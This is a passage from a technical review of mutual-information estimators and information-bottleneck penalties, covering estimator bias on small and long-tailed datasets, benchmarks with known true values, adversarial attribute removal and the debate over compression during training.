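The method was tested on artificial data with an effective size of about 800 combinations of code and label. Its bias was low even with 120 samples, or 0.15 per combination, where the histogram and two established Bayesian methods gave values that were too high. The bias was also small in a second test, where 80% of the samples had a code that occurred only once. Some bias appeared when the label probabilities clustered at three separate values, which the prior can't represent, but the method still did better than the others. It needs a well-sampled label and at least some repeated codes. Continuous features never repeat, and rounding 256 coordinates to two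 values each still leaves 2²⁵⁶ possible codes, so a bottleneck layer would need much coarser codes for the method to be useful.

### Few examples per class and domain

Penalties that compare domains within each class divide the data further. For I(Z;D|Y), the histogram bias within a class that has N_y images and K domains is (R − 1)(K − 1)/2N_y. The average over classes weights this by N_y/N, so N_y cancels. Every class contributes the same amount, however rare it is, and the total for C classes is

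C(R − 1)(K − 1)/2N

A batch of 96 PACS images, drawn from seven classes and three training domains, has fewer than five images on average for each combination of class and domain. With ten feature bins, the bias is 0.66 nats, which is too large for a quantity that cannot exceed ln 3, or 1.10 nats. On 7,500 training images, the bias would be 0.008 nats, which is small enough for this estimate.

*Separation-Utility Pareto Frontier* (Xu, 2026) derives this formula for a fairness penalty of the same form, with a sensitive attribute in place of the domain. The penalty averages the predicted probabilities within each combination of true label and group, then measures how far the groups differ. One of Xu's datasets has 2,500 people, 20 occupations and nine groups. If the penalty used counts of predicted occupations instead, the formula would give a bias of 0.61 nats on the whole dataset and 0.003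 nats on a larger version with 576,000 people. Xu treats these figures only as a reference because averaged probabilities vary less than counts.

Xu also argues that overestimating dependence is the safer error, whereas an adversary or a variational bound can miss a dependence. That is right for an audit, where a low value should be evidence of little dependence. The argument is weaker for a training loss, because part of the gradient then goes toward removing between-group differences that exist only in the batch.

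Learned bounds have no fixed bias formula, but small cells can still raise or lower them. Fischer's conditional entropy bottleneck (CEB) compares each image's encoding with q(z|y), a distribution learned for its class. If a class has only one training image, q(z|y) can match that image's encoding exactly, making the penalty zero however much Z reveals about the image.

The error shrinks with more images but keeps the same sign. Suppose the features of a class spread along ten coordinates, by much more than the encoder's noise, and q(z|y) has the right width but a centre estimated from n images. That centre is the average of the images, so it lies closer to them than the true centre does. The penalty is therefore too low by about 5/n nats on the training images, and too high by about as much on new images from the same class. The error is one nat for five images and 0.01 nats for 500. On the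 training set, the CEB penalty can thus fall below the information it is supposed to bound, with the largest shortfall in the rarest classes. A fixed centre, such as the text embedding that Lyou and colleagues use, doesn't shift toward the training images, though it may be in the wrong place.

IIB's estimate of I(Y;D|Z) tends to be too high. It is the loss of a shared label classifier minus the loss of one that also takes the domain as input, and the second classifier can fit more of the noise in the training data. In large samples of N examples, even a useless extra parameter lowers the training loss by about 1/(2N) on average. In the toy example, the representation that keeps only the background, which agrees with the label 90% of the time in one domain and 80% in the other, has a true I(Y;D|Z) of 0.010 nats. Letting the label probabilities depend on the domain adds two parameters, so with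 100 images the bias is also about 0.010. A blurred but invariant shape, whose true value is zero, would then get a penalty of about 0.010 and the background about 0.020, and the noise in each estimate is about as large as the difference.

The inflation grows with the number of parameters in the classifier. If each of three PACS domains had its own linear classifier on 256 features, the domain-aware model would have 3,084 more parameters than the shared one. With 7,500 images, that implies a bias of roughly 0.2 nats. On held-out images the bias becomes negative, because the overfitted domain-aware model does worse there. If the shared classifier is also large enough to memorise the training labels, both losses approach zero, and so does the difference between them, whatever the true value. The direction of the error therefore depends on which of the two classifiers overfits.

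There is a little evidence on how much this matters in practice. On rotated MNIST, Li and colleagues varied the weight of the I(Y;D|Z) term from 1 to 100, and accuracy stayed between 94.7% and 95.3% with linear classifiers and between 96.8% and 97.3% with nonlinear ones. By contrast, raising the weight of the I(X;Z) penalty from 0.0001 to 0.001 cut accuracy to 61% and 63%. So a badly inflated domain term does not seem to have reduced accuracy there, but rotated MNIST is the easy case, with 70,000 images in ten classes.

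### Long-tailed datasets

Long-tailed datasets, which have a few common classes and many rare ones, should be the hard case. ImageNet-LT has 1,000 classes with between 5 and 1,280 training images each. *Mixture of Balanced Information Bottlenecks for Long-Tailed Visual Recognition* (Lan, Cai and colleagues, 2025) uses it to test a bottleneck method called BIB and a variant, MBIB, that applies the same loss at several depths of the network. The paper reports accuracy but does not measure information. The table gives the accuracies, in percent, for a ResNeXt-50 network on a test set with the same number of images in each class.

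| Method | Over 100 images | 20 to 100 | Under 20 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cross-entropy | 65.9 | 37.5 | 7.7 | 44.4 |
| Cross-entropy rebalanced by class size | 62.2 | 48.8 | 29.7 | 51.4 |
| BIB | 64.7 | 51.2 | 32.7 | 53.9 |
| MBIB | 67.0 | 52.8 | 33.5 | 55.7 |

Rebalancing the loss adds 22 points for the rarest classes, and BIB adds 3 more. BIB adds almost as much for the common classes (2.5 points), so it does not seem to fix a problem specific to rare ones. Lan and colleagues also measured the ratio of the scatter of test images within a class to the distance between class centres, using a long-tailed version of CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. For BIB's compressed features, the ratio was 0.80 in common classes and 1.15 in rare ones. The network thus collapses the rare classes less well on new images, as one would expect if it had learned their centres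 from a few examples.

However, BIB probably does not compress in the way the other penalties do. Its third loss term brings the predictions from the compressed features Z close to those from the earlier features V. Lan and colleagues justify this by equating the superfluous information, I(V;Z|Y), with the difference I(V;Y) − I(Z;Y), but that difference is the label information that Z has lost. If Z copies V, the difference is zero, yet Z keeps all the superfluous information. The third term therefore protects the predictive information, which may be what rare classes need most. The gains in the table are not evidence that a penalty on superfluous information works with five images per class.

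## Tests of estimators on data with a known true value

The theorems limit what a guaranteed lower bound can achieve, but an estimator without a guarantee might still be accurate on ordinary data. Researchers test this by building datasets whose true mutual information they know. The results depend heavily on how they build the datasets, since the same estimator can be nearly exact on one kind of data and useless on another.

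### Gaussians, masked images and SMILE

The standard early test, which *On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information* used in 2019, draws pairs of Gaussian vectors with d coordinates each. Matching coordinates have correlation ρ, so the true mutual information is −(d/2) ln(1 − ρ²). The experimenter raises ρ in steps during training and checks whether the estimate tracks the true value. Every training step uses new samples, so the critic cannot memorise them, and a good result is only weak evidence that the estimator works on small datasets.

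Song and Ermon tested estimators on images, for which no formula gives the true value, by checking whether the estimates were consistent with each other. One variable was an image and the other was the top few rows of the same image. The estimate should be zero with no rows visible and rise as more rows appear (independence). Adding a second copy of the image to the first variable and a more heavily masked copy to the second should not change the estimate (data processing). Using two unrelated images instead of one should double the estimate (additivity). No estimator passed all three tests. InfoNCE, for example, cannot double an estimate that is already near its ceiling of ln n. Passing all three would not prove that an estimator is accurate, because one that always gave half the true value would also pass.

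For a critic f trained to tell true pairs from independent ones, the clipped estimator from the same paper is

SMILE = average over true pairs of f − ln (average over independent pairs of clip(e^f, e^−τ, e^τ))

SMILE's clip function replaces values below e^−τ with e^−τ and values above e^τ with e^τ. In the earlier example with a true value of 10 nats, NWJ gave 11 nats in most batches of 64 and −333 in a rare one. With the exact density ratio and τ = 5, SMILE gives 15 nats in most batches and 9.2 in the rare one. Clipping prevents the extreme negative estimates, but the typical estimate is now 5 nats too high.

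### Real images with a known value

Lee and Rhee set the true mutual information between real images by pairing different images of the same class, as in the earlier example with zeros and ones. The two images share only their class, so their mutual information is at most the entropy of the class, and it equals that entropy if a classifier can identify the class of every image without error. Each zero or one contributes 0.693 nats, so pictures made of four such digits share 2.77 nats. To get lower values, Lee and Rhee flip the second image's label with probability β before they choose the image. With β = 0.1, each digit carries 0.368 nats, like the two coins that agree nine times in ten. They did the same with numerical embeddings of positive and negative film reviews.

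The table gives root-mean-square errors, in nats, for ten binary labels and a batch size of 64. MINE here is the Donsker–Varadhan (DV) estimator with a moving average that steadies its training.

| Data | True value | NWJ | DV | InfoNCE | MINE | SMILE, τ = 1 | SMILE, τ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 1.39 | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.24 |
| Images | 1.39 | 0.37 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.26 | 0.30 |
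| Text | 1.39 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.22 | 0.27 |
| Gaussian | 6.93 | 2.07 | over 2,000 | 2.97 | 0.97 | 0.83 | 0.89 |
| Images | 6.93 | 0.87 | 2.14 | 2.84 | 1.25 | 1.42 | 2.08 |
| Text | 6.93 | 1.13 | 1.06 | 2.92 | 0.99 | 0.39 | 0.60 |

When the true value is 1.39 nats, the choice of estimator makes little difference. Part of the error at this value comes from the first training steps after each change in the true value, before the critic has adjusted. At 6.93 nats, the best estimator depends on the type of data, and a ranking on Gaussian data poorly predicts the ranking on images. InfoNCE's error is almost the same on all three types of data because its estimate cannot exceed 4.16 nats, which is 2.77 nats below the true value.

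Lee and Rhee varied the number of independent binary labels rather than the number of classes, and they did not vary the batch size. Ten binary labels amount to 1,024 classes. Estimates became unreliable above roughly 4 independent sources of information for Gaussian data, 36 for images and 64 for text.

The form of the critic mattered more than its size. A joint critic, which feeds both inputs into one network, worked on all the data. A separable critic, which embeds each input on its own and takes the dot product, worked on images and text but was often noisy on Gaussians. A bilinear critic, which has a single trainable matrix between the inputs, was inaccurate on images and text. Increasing the critic's depth from one layer to five made no consistent difference.

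The last three of Lee and Rhee's seven scenarios concern the input. When the images shared one bit of information, resizing them from 100 to 10,000 pixels had almost no effect on the estimates. Putting the digits on unrelated photographs had a larger effect, even though it leaves the true value unchanged. With a true value of 1.39 nats, every estimator lost accuracy once the photographs exceeded about 40% of full brightness, and at full brightness all except MINE gave roughly zero. A busy background could therefore easily lead someone using these estimates to conclude wrongly that an encoder has discarded the class.

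Finally, they estimated the information between the features of paired images at each layer of a ResNet-50. Later layers compute their features from earlier ones, so the true value cannot rise with depth, but the estimates rose. The estimates for the early layers must therefore have been too low. Differences in estimates between layers can reflect how easily a critic extracts the information rather than how much each layer contains.

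### Correcting InfoNCE

An InfoNCE critic never learns the correct scale of the density ratio r. InfoNCE-anchor, by Ryu and colleagues, fixes the scale by adding the answer "none of these", with a fixed weight ν:

probability of candidate i = r(a,bᵢ) / (ν + Σⱼ r(a,bⱼ))

probability of "none" = ν / (ν + Σⱼ r(a,bⱼ))

Some training examples contain no true partner, and for these the correct answer is "none". Multiplying every critic output r by ten lowers the predicted probability of "none", so the best critic has to output the true density ratio. The mutual-information estimate is the average of ln r over true pairs.

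Ryu and colleagues tested it on Lee and Rhee's Gaussian, digit and review data, with true values from 1.39 to 6.93 nats, a batch size of 64 and 20 runs. It followed the true value more closely than the other estimators did on all three. A version with only one candidate did about as well on the Gaussians but worse on the digits and reviews.

The estimator is correct with unlimited data and a critic that can represent the density ratio. If either condition fails, the estimate can be too high or too low. These experiments show little about how quickly the estimator's accuracy declines on small datasets, because Lee and Rhee's method forms new pairs throughout training.

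### No universal winner

The benchmark that Foresti and colleagues published in July 2026 compares three families of estimators. The non-parametric ones, KSG and WKL, use distances between nearest neighbours and train no network. The variational ones are MINE, NWJ and InfoNCE. The generative ones, MINDE-C and MINDE-J, train diffusion models and compare how the models remove noise from one variable with and without the other as input.

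The first part of the benchmark uses artificial distributions with one to three coordinates per variable and true mutual information from 0 to 10 nats. Some are Gaussian, some have heavy tails, and some mix discrete and continuous variables. Others are Gaussians bent by an invertible network into moons, circles or S-shaped curves. The bending leaves the mutual information unchanged but made it much harder to estimate with every estimator.

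In these low dimensions, the nearest-neighbour methods were more accurate than the variational ones, especially at high mutual information, and used less time and memory. However, when Foresti and colleagues compare families of estimators, they represent each family by the member that came closest to the true value on each dataset. A user who doesn't know the true value can't choose an estimator this way, so the comparison shows the best each family can do rather than what a user should expect.

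More data reduced the variational estimators' error only up to a point. With one coordinate per variable, their average error was 1.9 to 3.2 nats with 100 samples, about 1.5 to 1.9 with 500, and still 1.1 to 1.7 with 10,000. They were reasonably accurate with 500 samples when the true mutual information was low, but remained inaccurate when it was high, even with 10,000.

The generative estimators did best when the variables had many coordinates and high mutual information. With 64 coordinates per variable, 100,000 samples and a true value of 128 nats, MINDE-C estimated about 100 nats on Gaussian data, but only 50 on uniform variables with the same dependence. The sharp edges of a uniform distribution are hard for a diffusion model to learn, even though they don't affect the mutual information. The generative estimators also needed the most data of the three families and tended to overestimate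 when there were few samples.

The second part uses real images. Foresti and colleagues paired digits by class, as Lee and Rhee had done. They also paired digits by brightness, which can carry more information because it is continuous. They then paired CIFAR-10 photographs by class and gave the estimators a trained network's features instead of pixels. The table gives the errors in nats.

| Data | True value | KSG | MINE | NWJ | InfoNCE | MINDE-C |
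|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits paired by class, raw pixels | 2.3 | Too slow | 0.40 | 1.36 | Too slow | 0.51 |
| Digits paired by brightness, raw pixels | 5 | Too slow | 2.30 | 3.49 | Too slow | 0.93 |
| Photographs, 16 features | 2.3 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.12 |
| Photographs, 512 features | 2.3 | Too slow | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.03 | Unstable |

On 16 features, KSG was almost exact at every true value tested, while WKL's error always equalled the true value, as if it had returned zero each time. MINDE-J was wrong by 4 to 6.5 nats. The variational estimators were accurate on both sets of features.

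Foresti and colleagues conclude that compressing the data first helps even neural estimators. That seems right for class information, but the feature network had already largely separated the classes. Their result on raw digits also looks worse than that of Lee and Rhee, who found that the number of pixels made no difference. Much of the gap probably arises because Lee and Rhee used two classes and kept forming new pairs, whereas Foresti and colleagues used ten classes and 50,000 pairs without duplicates.

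Some distributions are hard for any estimator. Suppose A and B both take the same "failure" value 99% of the time, and otherwise share one of 1,000 equally common values. The true mutual information, which is the average log density ratio, is 0.125 nats. The log ratio is 0.01 nats for a failure pair and 11.5 for any other pair. With 64 pairs, the standard error is 0.14 nats, larger than the true value, even when the density ratio is known exactly. Foresti and colleagues included a distribution of this kind and found that the estimates were biased because the networks failed to learn the rare part.

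### Estimates from 256 samples

Abdelaleem, Martini and Nemenman (2025), in *Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data*, argue that the number of dimensions in which two variables depend on each other matters for estimation, not the number of dimensions in the recorded data. Their main test starts with two 10-dimensional Gaussian vectors that share 2.77 nats of mutual information. Two fixed random networks then convert the vectors into 500 numbers each, and the estimator receives only those numbers.

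When the dataset is finite, the estimate on the training data keeps rising past the true value as the critic memorises pairs. The estimate on held-out data rises at first and then collapses. Nothing in the training curve marks the right place to stop. Abdelaleem and colleagues therefore propose the following procedure:

1. Start with InfoNCE. If the estimate gets close to the logarithm of the batch size, use larger batches or switch to SMILE. If InfoNCE and SMILE disagree substantially, use SMILE with a regularised critic.
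2. Choose a critic that suits the data, such as a convolutional network for images. A separable critic is convenient because one can set the number of dimensions, k, in which it embeds each variable.
3. After each pass through the data, compute the estimate on the training data and on a held-out batch. Find the pass with the highest held-out estimate, and record the training estimate from that pass.
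4. Split the data at random into γ equal parts, for γ from 1 to 10. Repeat step 3 on every part, and take the mean and standard deviation for each γ.
5. Start with k = 1 and increase it until the estimates stop rising.
6. Fit a quadratic curve to the estimates as a function of γ. If the quadratic coefficient is more than a tenth of the linear one, drop the largest γ and fit again. If this leaves only γ up to 5, report that the estimation failed. Also check whether the points at large γ lie systematically below the fitted line.
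7. Otherwise, fit a straight line and report its value at γ = 0, along with the line's prediction interval.

The extrapolation in the last two steps corrects for bias. Many estimators have a bias proportional to 1/N, so halving the data doubles it, and γ = 0 corresponds to unlimited data. For example, a histogram estimate with ten feature bins and ten classes is too high by about 0.08 nats with 500 images and 0.16 nats with 250. Extending a straight line through the two estimates to γ = 0 removes this bias. Step 3 uses the training estimate because the held-out estimate tends to be too low, though the argument for this depends on the critic already being close to the best possible one.

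The regularised critic in step 1 has its own information bottleneck. It adds noise to both embeddings and includes the VIB rate of each in the loss, with a small weight, to prevent the critic from assigning a precise, unique code to each training pair. When the true value was 5.55 nats, ordinary SMILE overestimated it badly as the dataset grew, while the regularised version was accurate from about 100 samples.

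With 256 samples of the 500-dimensional data, the full procedure gave 2.84 ± 0.14 nats, which is within the stated uncertainty of the true value, 2.77. With 16,384 samples, the estimate was less accurate. It was 2.56 ± 0.07 nats, below the true value by about three times the stated uncertainty. This uncertainty accounts for the scatter of points around the fitted line but not for an error shared by all of them.

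Other methods did much worse on the same data. KSG gave between 0.7 and 1.9 nats. MINDE-C and MINDE-J gave 91 and 285 nats with 16,384 samples and failed completely with 256. GAN-DIME, which is closely related to the one-candidate version of InfoNCE-anchor, gave 2.43 nats with the larger sample and 0.79 with the smaller. The 0.79 estimate passed the curvature test, so step 6 includes a second check.

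The checks also miss errors caused by a weak critic. Abdelaleem and colleagues ran the procedure on a standard suite of 40 artificial datasets with 10,000 samples each, and it generally matched or improved on plain InfoNCE. But on two datasets that twist Gaussians into spirals, it gave 0.69 ± 0.04 and 0.64 ± 0.04 nats, when the true value was 1.02. Neither curve bent enough to trigger a warning. A critic with 256 units per layer instead of 16 gave 0.99 and 1.04. The curvature test then rejected the 1.04, even though it was much closer to the true value than the estimate the test had accepted from the smaller critic. It is therefore worth also trying a larger critic, whatever the plot looks like.

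A more basic condition is that the dependence has few dimensions. When Abdelaleem and colleagues spread the same 2.77 nats over 100 dimensions instead of 10, the estimate captured only part of the information, even with about 100,000 samples. With 500 dimensions, it stayed far too low at every sample size. In their Gaussian analysis, the number of samples needed just to detect the dependence grows roughly as the square of the number of shared dimensions divided by the mutual information.

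Class labels look like a favourable case, since the shared information has few dimensions. With pairs of noisy digits from the same class, 16,384 samples gave an estimate of 2.17 ± 0.08 nats, against a true value of 2.30. The estimates became unreliable below about 4,000 samples, so this task needs thousands of samples. On CIFAR-10 photographs, the estimates from a critic trained from scratch were still rising at around 100,000 samples.

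Placing a fixed pretrained network in front of the critic gave stable values with far fewer photographs, about 2.1 nats for CIFAR-10 and 2.8 for the 100 classes of CIFAR-100. Abdelaleem and colleagues treat these values as an empirical upper bound. But a fixed network cannot add information, so by the data processing inequality the true value for the features is a lower bound on the true value for the photographs. The pretrained network makes the estimate stable by changing what is estimated to the information its features share. That may be the right quantity for a bottleneck penalty, which also acts on features.

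### An estimator trained on simulated datasets

All the neural estimators discussed so far train a new network for each dataset. In *MIST*, Gritsai, Richards and colleagues (2025) trained one network for all datasets. They simulated 625,000 datasets from 16 families of distributions, each with 10 to 500 samples, 2 to 32 dimensions and a known mutual information of up to about 40 nats. The network, also called MIST, takes a whole dataset as input and outputs a single estimate, and it is trained to minimise the squared error. A second version outputs quantiles, which give an interval.

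The table gives the typical errors (root mean square, in nats) on new simulated datasets.

| Families of distributions | Samples | KSG | MIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seen in training | 10 to 100 | 5.5 | 1.8 |
| Seen in training | 300 to 500 | 5.2 | 0.5 |
| Not seen in training | 10 to 100 | 6.1 | 2.8 |
| Not seen in training | 300 to 500 | 6.6 | 3.0 |

MIST is far more accurate than KSG in every row, and it needs only one pass through the network. More samples make it much more accurate on families in its training data but not on new ones, which suggests that the remaining error on new families comes from what the network learned rather than from a shortage of data. An average error of 3 nats may be tolerable when true values go up to 40, but it is more than the entropy of a ten-class label.

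The intervals are also less reliable for new families. The true value was above the stated upper limit in 27.5% of cases for new families, compared with 4.3% for familiar ones. MIST roughly passed Song and Ermon's consistency test for independence but failed their tests for data processing and additivity. Gritsai and colleagues therefore warn that MIST may not be reliable as a training objective.

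MIST's developers offer a partial safeguard that measures how far a dataset lies from the simulated datasets in the network's internal features. This distance had a rank correlation of 0.69 with the size of the error, so it can flag many large errors but not all. The developers also recommend first reducing data to fewer than 32 dimensions, and they list discrete distributions among the cases where MIST may fail. Class and domain labels are discrete, so estimating I(Z;Y) or I(Z;D) would need a version trained on simulated labels.

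## Whether the penalty needs an accurate estimate

An estimate of mutual information can be wrong by several nats and still make a good penalty, because training uses only the penalty's gradient. An estimate that is always 5 nats too high has exactly the right gradient. If the estimate is always ten times too high, its gradient still has the right direction, and making β ten times smaller corrects its size. Errors do harm when the offset or factor changes with the encoder, since the encoder can then lower the penalty without discarding the intended information. *On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information* ends by suggesting that better methods may exist for people who need only the gradient.

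The variance penalty of Ahuja and colleagues is at best a crude bound on mutual information, but using it still improved results on coloured digits by 11.5 points. In that experiment they applied it to a hidden layer without added noise, where variance does not bound mutual information.

### Tighter bounds, worse features

In *On Mutual Information Maximization for Representation Learning*, Tschannen, Djolonga and colleagues tested whether better estimates give better features. They cut each MNIST digit into a top and a bottom half, encoded each half with its own network, and trained both networks without labels to maximise a lower bound on the mutual information between the two encodings. They then froze the top-half encoder and trained a linear classifier to recognise the digit from its output. For comparison, a linear classifier on the raw pixels of the top half gets about 85% right, and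 an ordinary supervised network about 94%.

In one experiment, Tschannen and colleagues trained encoders that were invertible by design. An invertible encoder loses no information, so the true mutual information is the same for all weights and its gradient is zero. Yet the InfoNCE and NWJ estimates both rose during training, and so did the classifier's accuracy. Everything these encoders learned therefore came from the estimators' errors. The researchers also trained another such encoder to make the digits hard to classify. Classification from its output was less accurate than from raw pixels, although its true mutual information was just as high.

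Another experiment compared three critics. The most flexible, a network that takes both encodings together, gave the highest NWJ value and so the tightest bound, but its features barely beat raw pixels. A bilinear critic, which combines the two encodings using only a matrix, gave the loosest bound and better features. Encoder design also affected feature quality. A convolutional encoder gave clearly better features than a fully connected one trained to the same value of the bound, 2 or 4 nats, even though both reach about 94% accuracy with supervised training.

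One explanation is that a simple critic can recognise a matching pair only if the encoder puts the two halves close together in a simple geometric sense, which also helps a linear classifier. A flexible critic can recognise pairs that are not arranged so simply, so training puts less pressure on the encoder to arrange them that way.

These experiments show that the form of a bound can influence the features more than its accuracy does, which fits Federici and colleagues' finding that a network's architecture affects what VIB discards first. But the experiments maximise information and involve no domain shift, so they don't show that a loose bound is safe to minimise.

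### The scale of the penalty

Even if a penalty's gradient points in the right direction, its weight β must be well chosen. In the rotated MNIST tests of Li and colleagues, raising β from 0.0001 to 0.001 cut accuracy from 97% to 63%. They searched between these two values on the DomainBed datasets, so their range included settings that can sharply reduce accuracy.

It is not obvious why a weight of 0.001 lowers accuracy so much. Even a rate of 69 nats, the highest that Alemi and colleagues measured on MNIST, would add only 0.07 to the loss at that weight, while misclassifying a third of the images adds far more. Minimising the exact objective would therefore not lead to that many errors on the training images. The explanation could be the weight of 100 on the domain term, the optimiser, or a loss of accuracy only at unseen angles.

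Multiplying an estimate by ten has the same effect as multiplying β by ten, and the surrogates differ from the true value by more than a factor of ten. In the earlier low-noise example, the variance bound gave 18 nats when the true value was at most 0.325. Tuning β compensates for such errors of scale, but a value copied from a paper may be useless for a different penalty, network or noise level.

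### Learning the features before setting the rate

Tavakoli and Bose (2026), in *What Should an Information Bottleneck Encoder Learn?*, keep the penalty out of feature learning altogether. Their starting point is the exact solution for jointly Gaussian variables. The best encoder converts the input to a fixed set of independent directions, each with variance 1 and a correlation ρ with the target. It then multiplies each direction by a gain α and adds noise of variance 1. With β on the compression term, as elsewhere here,

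α² = (ρ²/β − 1) / (1 − ρ²) if β is below ρ², and α = 0 otherwise

At β = 0.5, a direction with ρ = 0.9 gets a gain of 1.8, and one with ρ = 0.6 gets a gain of 0. Changing β changes the gains but never the directions, so a poorly scaled penalty would make only the gains wrong, and those are easy to reset.

For other data, Tavakoli and Bose prove that the same separation is possible if the fixed features keep all the information about the label. A suitable compressor acting on those features can then reach the bottleneck optimum at every β. If the features lose a little label information, the loss in the objective is bounded, but only loosely. For ten classes and 0.01 nats of lost information, the bound is 0.41 nats.

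Their experiments use MNIST, street-view house numbers (SVHN) and two sets of small photographs (CIFAR-10 and STL-10), with 5,000 training images from each. They trained a network with ordinary cross-entropy and froze it. Then, for each β, they trained a small compressor and decoder on the network's ten output class probabilities. The baseline is a VIB model trained from scratch for each β. The table gives results for models trained on all four datasets pooled.

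| β | Frozen features, accuracy (%) | Frozen features, rate (nats) | VIB, accuracy (%) | VIB, rate (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 71.1 | 11.6 | 68.5 | 19.1 |
| 0.036 | 70.5 | 5.1 | 66.7 | 6.6 |
| 0.134 | 68.1 | 3.2 | 60.7 | 3.3 |
| 0.259 | 64.2 | 2.5 | 43.6 | 1.7 |
| 0.5 | 53.1 | 1.5 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Over all eight values of β, the frozen features averaged 67.1% and VIB 57.1%. Most of the difference comes from strong compression, where VIB discards everything and guesses. The exact objective favors copying the label over guessing. When each image has one correct label and β = 0.5, copying has a loss of about 1.15 nats and guessing has a loss of 2.3. But the training loss replaces the exact terms with bounds, and on the test images it is almost the same for the frozen features (2.26), which are right half the time, and for VIB (2.29), which guesses.

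The same β also leads to different rates. When Tavakoli and Bose compared models at equal measured rates, VIB had the lower cross-entropy at rates above about 4 nats. The frozen features therefore help by avoiding collapse, not by compressing better. They also cut training time by about half.

Two of the theorems concern domains. Under covariate shift, where p(y|x) stays the same, the label information that the frozen features lose in a new domain is at most ϱ times what they lose in the old one. As in Javidian's bound, ϱ is the largest ratio of the new density to the old, so it is finite only if the supports overlap. The guarantee also assumes that the compressor is retrained on the new domain, so it applies to adaptation rather than to a domain never seen in training.

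The other theorem covers pooled domains in which each input reveals its domain. The label information lost on the pool is then the average loss within the domains plus I(Y;D|F), where F is the frozen features. Li and colleagues' method penalises this last term. The term is important for Tavakoli and Bose's pool because they matched labels by number, so a handwritten digit and a photograph of an animal can share a label. A classifier has to know which dataset an image came from to interpret its label. On three of the four datasets, the estimated loss of label information was indeed larger for the pooled network than for separate networks.

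None of the experiments tests an unseen domain, and the method would probably help little there, because the frozen features come from ordinary training and contain whatever shortcut it learns. If the frozen classifier relies partly on the background, its class probabilities already combine background and shape, and a compressor that receives only those probabilities can't remove one and keep the other. Separation makes β easier to set, but a penalty can change which features a network learns only if it is applied while the network is learning them.

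### An adversary at chance

A more serious error occurs when the encoder lowers the estimate by causing the network that computes it to fail. Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, measured this with Twitter messages. They trained encoders to predict either a message's sentiment or whether it mentioned another user, and trained an adversary to predict the author's race, gender or age group from the encoder's features. They used a gradient reversal layer to train the encoder against the adversary, as in domain-adversarial training. Each attribute had two equally common values, so chance accuracy was 50%.

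In the experiment with race and sentiment, the adversary's accuracy fell to 49.0%, which would normally count as success. Elazar and Goldberg then froze the encoder and trained a new classifier with the same architecture on the same messages. It predicted race with 56.0% accuracy, and with 59.7% accuracy on messages the encoder had never seen. The table compares newly trained classifiers on encoders with and without adversarial training.

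| Main task | Attribute | Without an adversary (%) | With an adversary (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Race | 64.5 | 56.0 |
| Mention | Race | 71.5 | 63.1 |
| Mention | Gender | 60.1 | 58.5 |
| Mention | Age | 59.4 | 57.3 |

The adversaries all ended near 50% accuracy, yet most of the predictable information about gender and age remained. Larger adversaries, heavier weights and several adversaries at once helped somewhat, but none removed the information completely. Periodically resetting the adversary's weights during training did not improve the results further.

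Fano's inequality gives the minimum mutual information implied by an error rate. An accuracy of 56.0% in predicting a variable with two equally likely values implies at least 0.007 nats, and 63.1% implies at least 0.035 nats. These amounts are small, but the signals that separate domains in the toy examples were no larger, and the adversary's estimate was about zero.

*Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) gives a theoretical reason for such failures with linear classifiers. Suppose the unwanted attribute agrees with the main label on the examples closest to the decision boundary. An encoder that keeps the attribute can then give the main classifier a wider margin than one that removes it, while the adversary's accuracy is exactly the same for both, so training does not favor removing the attribute.

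VIB's rate is safer in this respect, because an upper bound can't hide information.

### Do networks compress during training?

Estimation errors matter most when the estimate is the result. In 2017, Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby reported that networks trained without a bottleneck penalty first fit the labels and then slowly compress the input. *Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2022) sets out this claim and suggests that the compression helps prevent overfitting. If so, ordinary training would already do part of what a penalty is meant to do.

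The original experiment used a small network with tanh activations and all 4,096 possible 12-bit inputs. It divided each neuron's output into 30 bins and computed the information from the bins. Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2018) reproduced the compression in *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*, but it disappeared when they replaced tanh with ReLU, which has no upper limit.

As the weight of a single tanh neuron grows, nearly all its outputs approach −1 or 1, so they fall into the two outermost bins and the binned information drops to about 0.69 nats. With ReLU, positive outputs keep spreading over more bins. Saxe and colleagues also found that networks can generalise without compressing, and vice versa.

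The original authors replied that their critics had estimated the information incorrectly. *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) then reported compression using estimators that adapt to the range of the activations. Lorenzen, Igel and Nielsen (2021), in *Information Bottleneck*, trained networks whose activations can take only 256 values, so they could compute the information exactly instead of estimating it. They also repeated the binned estimates on ordinary networks.

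| Method | tanh network | ReLU network |
|---|---|---|
| 30 bins | Compression in every layer | Estimates violate the data processing inequality |
| 100 bins | Compression still visible | No compression in hidden layers |
| Exact, 256 activation values | Compression in the last hidden layer and the output | Compression in the output only |

The exact results partly support both sides, and Lorenzen and colleagues say they could not settle the dispute. They found slight compression in the ReLU layers of a separate network that passed MNIST digits through a two-neuron layer. In wider networks, the exact information stayed at its maximum throughout training.

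*Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*, by Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues, explains that the binned values had measured clustering. In the noiseless tanh network, the true information is always ln 4,096, or 8.3 nats, and the estimates approach this constant as the bins shrink. With wider bins, the estimate falls when the network gathers inputs of the same class into tight clusters, even though no information is lost.

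They also added noise to the network so that the true mutual information could change. When they forced the weights to stay nearly orthonormal, the compression vanished, but test accuracy was 98%, compared with 97% without this constraint. This is evidence against the idea that good generalisation requires compression, though it comes from one small network and doesn't involve a new domain.

### Checks for a regulariser and for a measurement

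A bound has to be close to the true value when it is used as a measurement, but a regulariser has to produce a better model. The same formula can serve both purposes if it is computed differently for each. Tavakoli and Bose, for example, recompute the comparison distribution r(z) from each batch during training, so the penalty is not guaranteed to be a bound. For the rates they report, they fit r(z) on training images and freeze it before the test, which restores the guarantee.

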